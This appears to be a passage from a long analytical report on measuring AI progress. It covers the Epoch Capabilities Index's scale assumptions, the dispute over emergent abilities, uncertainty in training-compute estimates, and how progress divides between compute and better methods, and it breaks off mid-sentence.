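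This method needs extra assumptions. Only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test takers and benchmarks contain a score, and without those assumptions, repeated runs of the program settled on different axes. The lab had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. Assuming that new models are probably better also makes the index weaker evidence that they are, which is one reason to prefer Epoch AI's simpler version for drawing trends.

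A single number can still distort a trend if the skills behind it change. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this may have happened to the ECI. If the newer, harder benchmarks concentrate on reasoning, and developers have trained the newer models to reason, the index will rise faster than it would with a constant mix of tests. Lewis reran Epoch AI's code and found that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, as expected if this has happened. Lewis concedes that the finding is also consistent with an index that is working properly. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software can't show which explanation is right, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

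### Where the equal units come from

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show who won but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, and the two rises are also equal in Fahrenheit.

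The shape of a curve has meaning only on an interval scale, where units are equal throughout. Lizka (2026) points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that people look for speed-ups and inflection points in benchmark scores that have no natural units. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

That equality comes from the sigmoid in the index formula. With $p$ for the expected score, $C$ for capability, $D$ for difficulty and $\alpha$ for slope, the formula can be rearranged as:

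$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,(C - D)$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so equal steps in capability multiply the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. With a slope of 2, a step of half a unit multiplies the odds by 2.72. That step raises a model's success rate from 50 to 73 percent, or from 90 to 96 percent, and the two improvements are equal on the index.

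Benchmark results alone do not force this choice. Suppose we give every model a new number, $S = e^{C}$, and every benchmark a new difficulty, $E = e^{D}$. The formula becomes:

$$p = \frac{S^{\alpha}}{S^{\alpha} + E^{\alpha}}$$

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no result could favour the original over it. But the distances between models change. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are at 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65, so the two steps are nearly equal. On the new scale they are at about 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, and the second step is almost twice the first. A straight-line trend on the original scale becomes exponential on the new one.

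On the original scale, benchmark curves share one S-shape and differ only in position and steepness, whereas on the new scale the curves of harder benchmarks stretch over a wider range. Treating units at the top and bottom of the ECI as equal therefore means assuming that easy and hard benchmarks share one shape. This assumption is a convention that no existing theory of AI capability requires.

Ho and colleagues did try another shape. They replaced the sigmoid with a clipped line, on which scores rise in direct proportion to capability until they hit 0 or 100 percent and then stop. It fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the sigmoid. In both cases the typical miss was about 10 percentage points, which is too large to reveal small differences in shape. (These values of R² cover all the scores together, so they also give credit for knowing which benchmarks are hard.)

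This result is reassuring about the choice between a sigmoid and a clipped line, since the two are similar through the middle of the range, where benchmarks are most informative. However, the test compared only how well the curves fit, not the trends they produce. It also changed the shape for every benchmark at once, so it did not test the assumption that all benchmarks share the same shape.

Lewis notes that better data can sometimes settle such a question. Chess organisations switched their rating formula from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. With AI benchmarks, however, the scores near 0 and 100 percent that would distinguish the curves are mostly noise.

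When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, an early GPT-3 model scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than one and a half times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases in between had made the later step seem smaller, or that sparse data had made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions. Better data could test whether the early estimates are off, but couldn't rule out Lewis's explanation.

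### The same models on three scales

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizons rose in a straight line with their index, with an R² of 0.85. Their conversion, with the time horizon $H$ in minutes, is:

$$H = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

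GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours.

The table below shows four hypothetical models, each trained with ten times more compute than the one before and each half a unit higher on the index. It gives their time horizons from this conversion and their expected scores on a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 1.5.

| Training compute | Index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
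|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 50% |
| 10× | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 73% |
| 100× | 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 88% |
| 1,000× | 3.0 | 11 hours | 95% |

The index is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The time horizon curves sharply upward, with the last tenfold increase in compute adding more than nine hours and the one before it less than an hour and a half. The benchmark score flattens, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. All three columns are correct and put the four models in the same order, but a reader could take them as evidence of steady, accelerating and diminishing returns respectively.

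Even a real slowdown on the index can disappear when progress is measured in hours instead. If the three index gains were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 units, the time horizon would still grow by 14 minutes, then 55, then 146. For any curve that keeps rising, some order-preserving change of scale will make it straight.

Hours are a natural unit, unlike index points, but not necessarily the right one for capability. Lewis observes that if time horizons double every six months, the latest seven months always add more hours than all of earlier history. Few people would say that the latest model update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to the previous model. But hours are what matter to someone deciding how long a task to hand over to a model.

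Sudden breaks in a curve are less sensitive to the choice of scale than gradual ones. A smooth change of scale can't remove a sudden change in slope, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. If the slope of the index doubles at some point, the slope in hours doubles there too. But an index built from many tests may not be a smooth scale, and a break could appear where one group of benchmarks gives way to another with different properties.

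### An earlier dispute about metrics

Researchers had already argued about a bend that might come from the choice of metric. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance over a wide range of sizes and then improved abruptly.

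In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the scoring. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the idea with a metric of the form $x^n$. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability $x$, and only a fully correct answer earns credit. If errors are independent, the expected score is $x^{10}$. As $x$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 0.6, 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 percent. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the graph of the score looks flat and then rises sharply. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, smoother measures such as the probability of each token follow a predictable curve on the same tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable metric.

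Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied that a metric can be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. One of the continuous metrics in the dispute was the Brier score, which penalises the gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25 percent averages 0.75, half the first model's score, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

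Du and colleagues found that some abilities still appeared abruptly under continuous metrics, once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that some jumps remain, and names modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as examples.

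The dispute has not produced a single correct metric. Partial credit better shows whether a larger model is getting closer to solving a task, but all-or-nothing scoring is better for judging whether a program it writes will run. A jump in performance or a bend in a capability index is much stronger evidence of a real change if it appears under several reasonable metrics rather than just one.

### What supports the index

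The strongest evidence for the ECI's units is their link with METR's time horizons. Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that METR's results were not an input to the index at launch, so they were then an outside check, though they have since become an input. The index also predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and FrontierMath reached 0.97 but on only about ten models.

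This gives index points a meaning outside the formula. At launch, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so ten points meant tasks about four times as long, wherever on the tested range a model started. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relation for individual tasks. It estimated the difficulty of METR's 170 tasks from models' successes and failures, and compared it with the time the tasks take people. Each extra unit of difficulty went with a task about 2.26 times as long, with an R² of 0.81. A scale on which equal steps mean equal multiples of task length is more than an arbitrary ranking. However, *BRIDGE* isn't independent confirmation, because it uses METR's tasks and the same sigmoid, and the tasks mostly involve software.

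Ho and colleagues also report that the index broadly matches users' experience and experts' assessments of which models are better. This supports the order of the models, but not the distances between them. The yearly gain was also fairly stable, mostly staying between 0.43 and 0.64 units when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times. But random removal keeps the mix of skills about the same, so it can't rule out the drift that Lewis suspects.

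Lewis accepts that intuition can rule out absurd scales, such as the ECI raised to the power of 250, but thinks reading a curve's shape requires far more precision. The history of temperature measurement offers some hope. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points because the two liquids expand slightly differently. Physicists eventually developed a theory that could determine which was closer to the truth, but AI has no comparable theory yet.

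Some comparisons don't need equal units. If two developers' curves pass through the same stretch of the index and one is twice as steep there, it will still be twice as steep there under any smooth rescaling of the index. If a new model matches GPT-4 with a tenth of the training compute, the saving is tenfold whatever score the index gives GPT-4. Comparing the compute needed to reach the same capability therefore avoids the problem of units, provided that the compute figures are accurate.

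## How is training compute estimated, and what does it leave out?

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate most of the values on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to do this. One is to count the operations needed to train a model of a given size on a given amount of data. The other is to work out how many operations the hardware performed during the training run.

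### Counting the operations

When a language model processes a token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

The formula $6ND$ estimates training compute in FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, counting repeated tokens each time they are used. For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP, 12.5 percent below the 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

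The formula is less accurate for small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, counts the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Nearly 30 percent of that model's 213 million parameters are in tables that convert tokens into numbers, and looking up a number in a table takes almost no arithmetic. These tables are a much smaller share of the parameters in large models.

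Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. Pretraining it on about 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate based on the full parameter count would be 18 times too high.

### Timing the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

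$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI illustrates the calculation with ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, the training compute is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50 percent, it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP.

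Epoch AI counts operations when it can, because developers seldom report utilisation. Only 22 models in its analysis of what drives compute growth had a utilisation estimate.

Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for one week on one V100, but they didn't report the number format, which alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Most chips so far have run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training could raise a model's training compute figure without using more chips or time.

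### How uncertain the figures are

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, based on 90 percent intervals. The true value should be within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The top of a speculative interval is therefore nearly a thousand times the bottom. GPT-4 is labeled speculative because its estimate depends on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. The label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more certain than its label suggests.

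Many models have no training compute figure. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's training compute chart, which uses Epoch AI's data, and that most of the missing ones are frontier models. On a timeline of the leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie argues that companies could publish these numbers immediately, since they already have to track them for regulators.

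### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. This gave outsiders a rare chance to check public estimates, which had typically been too high. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He said the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models, which implies about 10²⁷ FLOP for those models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

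Outside estimates can go wrong by a lot because small errors compound. An analyst who knows neither the size of a model nor its training data may infer the size from the price of using it, then assume a ratio $r$ of training tokens to parameters. Substituting $D = rN$ into the first formula gives:

$$C \approx 6\,r\,N^2$$

An error in the model's size therefore counts twice. Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The formula then gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the first guess. Higher estimates for newer models rest on the same reasoning. *My picture of the present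 in AI* includes the argument that Claude Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to use 10²⁷ FLOP, which would require 1.2 trillion active parameters at 120 tokens per parameter.

Anthropic gives only an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and only for most of its models. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more. A model under the limit could have used 9 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁵ FLOP, which are almost a power of ten apart on the chart. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. But it covers only one training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, notes that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data.

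Overestimating compute for the models at the right-hand end of a chart can make a straight line appear to flatten. Suppose three models score 130, 140 and 150 on an index and used 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so that each tenfold increase in compute goes with ten more points. If an outsider puts the last model at 10²⁷ FLOP, the final gain per tenfold increase appears to fall from ten points to five. Similarly, a chart that looked straight with the inflated estimate would curve upwards after the correction. Kaplan attributes the low figures to better methods, so this upward curve would not show that compute itself had become more productive.

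The disclosure most undermines charts that fill gaps with informal guesses. Charts based only on Epoch AI's database change less, because they mostly omit the newest Claude models. OpenAI and Google have made no comparable disclosure for their leading models, so nobody outside those companies knows whether estimates for those models are also too high.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Even exact figures would leave open which operations to count. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Each whole-numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-4.5 was a big step in that direction. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing "aiming for another 10x jump",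 which required more chips than a single cluster could supply.

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 was clearly the stronger model, about 13 points higher on the public ECI scale in estimates by Ho and colleagues. On a plot of capability against training compute, GPT-5 is therefore above and to the left of GPT-4.5.

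Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they could achieve the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, though the saving varies between benchmarks. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training give about the same performance as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind. Applying the new techniques to GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could spare while competitors were catching up or pulling ahead.

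Including experiments in the compute count changes the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Counted this way, the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would look like a gain from more compute rather than a gain despite less compute.

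Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the larger runs, did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. The trend in the largest runs is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the most capable models used. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published the figure needed to check this.

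### Compute that the axis omits or blurs

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate than compute for pretraining. Generating an attempt at a task takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training the model on that attempt takes about six more. Outsiders seldom know how many attempts the model made or how many the developer discarded. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers are increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months. An estimate that covered only pretraining would then be too low by a factor of two, or 0.3 on a log₁₀ scale.

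A developer may also use a large model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the large one's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a model with 50 billion parameters trains on ten trillion tokens, including that trillion. Generating the synthetic data takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the small model takes 3 × 10²⁴. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting both its training and the synthetic data would move the small model from 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about one and a half powers of ten to the right.

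Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute estimate should include the compute used to train a larger model that helped produce it, and there is no obviously right answer. Leaving it out makes the small model look as if it achieved a lot with little compute, but including all of it counts the large model's training again for every smaller model it helped produce. The database includes a pretrained model's compute when a developer uses that model as a component, but a teacher that only supplies data is a different case.

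Developers use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 25,000 H100 chips about 116 days at 40 percent utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Some of the rest goes to serving customers, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. Developers find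 better methods through experiments, so a chart of final runs shows the resulting improvements but leaves out the compute used to find them.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer. A reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering uses about 100 times as much compute on that question as one that writes 1,000, even if both took the same amount to train. Because the ECI takes each model's highest score across its settings, the vertical axis includes the gains from long reasoning, but the horizontal axis doesn't include the compute used to produce them.

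### How random errors flatten the slope

Random errors in compute estimates make the fitted line too flat. An overestimate places a model too far right on the plot, where its score looks low for its compute, and an underestimate does the reverse. Because both errors flatten the line, they do not cancel out across many models.

Let $x$ be the true logarithm of a model's compute and $u$ the error in the estimate. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to the scores, ordinary least squares gives, on average:

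$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope} \times \frac{\operatorname{var}(x)}{\operatorname{var}(x) + \operatorname{var}(u)}$$

Suppose the true compute values have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log₁₀ units, so about two-thirds of the models lie within a tenfold range. If the errors in the compute estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted slope would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or about 74 percent, of the true slope. A true gain of 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute would appear as about 7.4 points.

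If we assume the errors are normally distributed, we can convert Epoch AI's three intervals into standard deviations. The table below shows how much of the slope would remain if every model on a chart had the same label.

| Label | Standard deviation of error | Slope left when true spread is 0.5 | Slope left when true spread is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.29 | 75% | 96% |
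| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.61 | 40% | 86% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.91 | 23% | 73% |

These errors have a fairly small effect on a long historical trend, because the models differ in compute by much more than the estimates are likely to be wrong. They can distort a slope fitted only to recent frontier models much more, because those models span a narrower range of compute. For example, if the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and every estimate is rated "likely", an analyst might find a slope of 8.6 across the whole history but only 4 in a narrow group of recent models, and wrongly conclude that returns had fallen by half.

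Some errors in compute estimates don't flatten the fitted line. If an analyst assigns one typical figure to a group of models, their true compute values scatter around that figure, which makes the trend noisier but doesn't bias its slope. Databases probably contain both this kind of error and the kind where estimates scatter around the true values, which does flatten the line, so dividing a fitted slope by 0.74 would not reliably correct it.

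### Errors that change over time

If every estimate were wrong by the same proportion, say three times too high, the whole line would move to the right but keep its slope. Errors that grow as developers become more secretive could change the slope.

Errors in compute estimates can distort comparisons between older models with well-documented training and newer models whose training is mostly secret. If each group has a true spread of 0.5, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the older group and 0.61 in the newer one, the fitted slopes would be 96 and 40 percent of their true values. A steady true gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute would then appear to fall from 9.6 to 4. The same errors could also hide a real change. If the true gain rose from 10 points to 24, both fitted slopes would be about 9.6.

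Errors that mostly go one way can also bend the line. Overestimates of compute like those Anthropic reported place recent models too far right and make returns appear to fall, but leaving out a growing amount of reinforcement learning or synthetic data places them too far left and makes returns appear to rise. These errors could partly cancel out, though no public data show how closely. A straight line at the right-hand end is therefore weak evidence that the true relationship is straight.

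### The models that are missing

An analyst can avoid the worst estimates by plotting only models whose compute is well known, but most of these are older or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For example, Meta published the size and token count of Llama 3.1 405B, which imply training compute of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers that use compute more efficiently are probably more secretive, since they have better methods to protect. If so, leaving out models with undisclosed compute biases the trend as well as making it less precise. Suppose two groups of developers both gain 10 points from each tenfold increase in compute, and the more efficient group always scores 8 points higher. At 10²⁵ FLOP both groups publish their compute figures, so the chart averages the two. At 10²⁶ only the less efficient group does. The average on the chart then rises by 6 points, which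 looks like diminishing returns even though both groups gained 10.

A chart restricted to models with known compute figures can be too steep in its early part and too flat in its later part. Older models score low partly because their methods were worse, which makes the early part steeper. Llama 3.1 405B may flatten the later part, because many researchers think Meta used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods.

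Epoch AI's third estimation method could fill some of the gaps. It fits curves to the benchmark scores of models with known compute, then uses them to estimate the compute behind other models from their scores. This is circular in a plot of capability against compute, because it places each missing model close to the existing trend whatever its real compute was. If a company has found a training method that reaches the same score with a third of the compute, the estimate will be about three times too high, and the chart will hide the improvement. Epoch AI marks these estimates in its database and advises researchers to exclude them from analyses of how benchmarks relate to compute.

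## How much of the rise is due to compute?

Developers improved their methods during the same years they increased their compute, so a line fitted to all the models combines the two effects. Its slope would not isolate the effect of compute even if every compute figure were exact.

The rise is well documented. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, David Owen found in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) that benchmark scores were moderately predictable from training compute. The same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto extracted a few components from benchmark scores and reported that these rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within certain model families. The gains Denain found on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 fit the same pattern across models from many developers and years.

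Ho and colleagues found that their near-straight line has a slope of 0.22 capability units per e-fold of compute, with a 95 percent interval of 0.19 to 0.24. An e-fold is a multiplication by about 2.72, so a tenfold increase is 2.30 e-folds. The line therefore rises by about half a unit for every tenfold increase in compute, slightly less than the rise from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

### Two causes that rise together

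To separate compute from methods, Ho and colleagues start from a simple equation:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

$C$ is a model's capability on the index and $F$ is its training compute. The slope $k$ stands for returns to scale, and $b$ for the quality of the methods. Any gap between two models comes from compute if they have the same $b$, and from methods if they have the same $F$.

Suppose $b$ rises by $\beta$ every year for all developers, and an analyst fits one line to all the models without looking at their dates. On average, the result is:

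$$\text{fitted slope} = k + \beta s$$

Here $s$ is the average number of years later that models are released for each extra e-fold of compute. If all the models came out at the same time, $s$ would be zero and the fitted slope would equal $k$. But models trained with more compute have tended to come out later, so the fitted slope is steeper than $k$. Adding more models makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

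Ho and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding release date to the regression. The result implied that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 20 a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. They use this figure only as a rough check, because compute and release date rise together so closely that a regression has little basis for separating their effects.

### The split by model family

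Their main method estimates $k$ from the slopes within model families. Models in a family share a training recipe, so they have the same $b$ and the slope should reflect compute alone. Three families had enough data, all made by Meta and with four models each. The average $k$ was 0.168, or 0.39 units per tenfold increase in compute.

With $k$ fixed at 0.168, subtracting $k \ln F$ from a model's capability gives its $b$. Among non-distilled frontier models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which is enough to offset a fall in $\ln F$ of 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{1.77}$, about six, every year.

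| Family | $k$ | Gain per tenfold compute | Yearly rise in $b$ | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20× |

A lower $k$ raises the last figure because it attributes more of the observed progress to $b$ and because any given rise in $b$ then replaces more compute. Once the statistical uncertainty within each family is included, the estimates range from a factor of 1 (no improvement) to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 slope least because they could not explain why it was so low, but they had no good grounds for dropping it.

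The estimate of $k$ comes from only twelve models from one company, yet the rest of the analysis depends on it. It may also be too low, because developers often train every size in a family on roughly the same amount of text, so compute rises only because the models get larger. A developer with a bigger budget would normally increase both the model size and the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and should gain more from the same increase in compute. The three families also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning, which may have a different slope from pretraining.

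### Why the frontier line is too steep

The following illustration shows how large the confounding could be. Ho and colleagues found that the best available models improved by 0.55 units a year. Suppose that the compute behind those models grew 4.5-fold a year, which is 1.50 e-folds. An analyst who plotted only these models would find a cross-model slope of:

$$\frac{0.55}{1.50} \approx 0.37 \text{ per e-fold}$$

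The apparent return on compute, 0.37, is more than twice the within-family slope of 0.168. At the within-family slope, compute would contribute 0.168 × 1.50, or about 0.25 units a year, and better methods the remaining 0.30. With methods held fixed, that slope predicts that a tenfold larger training run would add 0.39 units. Using 0.37 instead would predict 0.84 units, the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

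Ho and colleagues measured a slope of 0.22 across all models, which is much closer to 0.168. Their data include many small models released alongside large ones, so compute and date were less tightly linked than at the frontier. Putting their numbers into the formula above gives an $s$ of about 0.18 years, so an extra e-fold of compute went with a release date only two months later, compared with eight months in the frontier illustration. Errors in the compute figures also flatten a fitted slope, so the true link was probably somewhat stronger. Charts that show only record-setting models are worse for estimating returns to scale than charts of all models, even though they look cleaner.

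### How fast do methods improve?

There are many other estimates besides the sixfold figure. Ho and colleagues got a factor of about 5 when they included distilled models, which added the Qwen 2.5 family, and only 2.7 when they took $k$ from the line through all models. The 2.7 figure is too low by construction, because that value of $k$ includes some of the progress in methods as well as returns to scale.

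They also looked for pairs and short series of models that reached the same capability with less and less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Such comparisons are fragile. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

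*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates from other sources that nearly agree: a halving of the compute required every eight months, a guess of a fourfold gain each year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly gain inferred from the falling prices of open models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight-month figure comes from a study of pretraining, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted dozens of statistical models to its data and found a wide range of rates compatible with them.

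At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025. The analysis includes post-training and draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Both used unusually large amounts of compute for their capability, so almost any later model would look much more efficient. The estimate may still be right about how quickly followers can match an inefficient leader, but that differs from how quickly the best methods improve.

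At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds a gain of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size are held fixed. This estimate excludes the effect of better data, which may account for most of the total gain.

These rates imply very different shares of progress for compute. If compute grows by a factor $g$ a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor $r$ a year, compute's share is $\ln g / (\ln g + \ln r)$. The table gives this share for compute growth of 4.5-fold a year, as in the illustration, and 1.55-fold a year, or a tripling over two and a half years. For most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, compute grew even more slowly than that.

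| Estimate of $r$ | Compute's share if compute grows 4.5× a year | Compute's share if compute grows 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach, fixed data and size) | 76% | 48% |
| 3× (prices of open models) | 58% | 29% |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 46% | 20% |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 35% | 14% |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 27% | 10% |

Compute's estimated share of the rise depends as much on the growth rate of compute as on the disputed rate of progress in methods. An analyst who assumes that the most capable models used as much compute as the largest training runs will greatly overestimate that share. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a rough judgement that algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress, which fits the right-hand column much better than the left.

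### A regression on 809 models

The best case for compute comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. For each model they estimated compute with the formula $6ND$ and then fitted:

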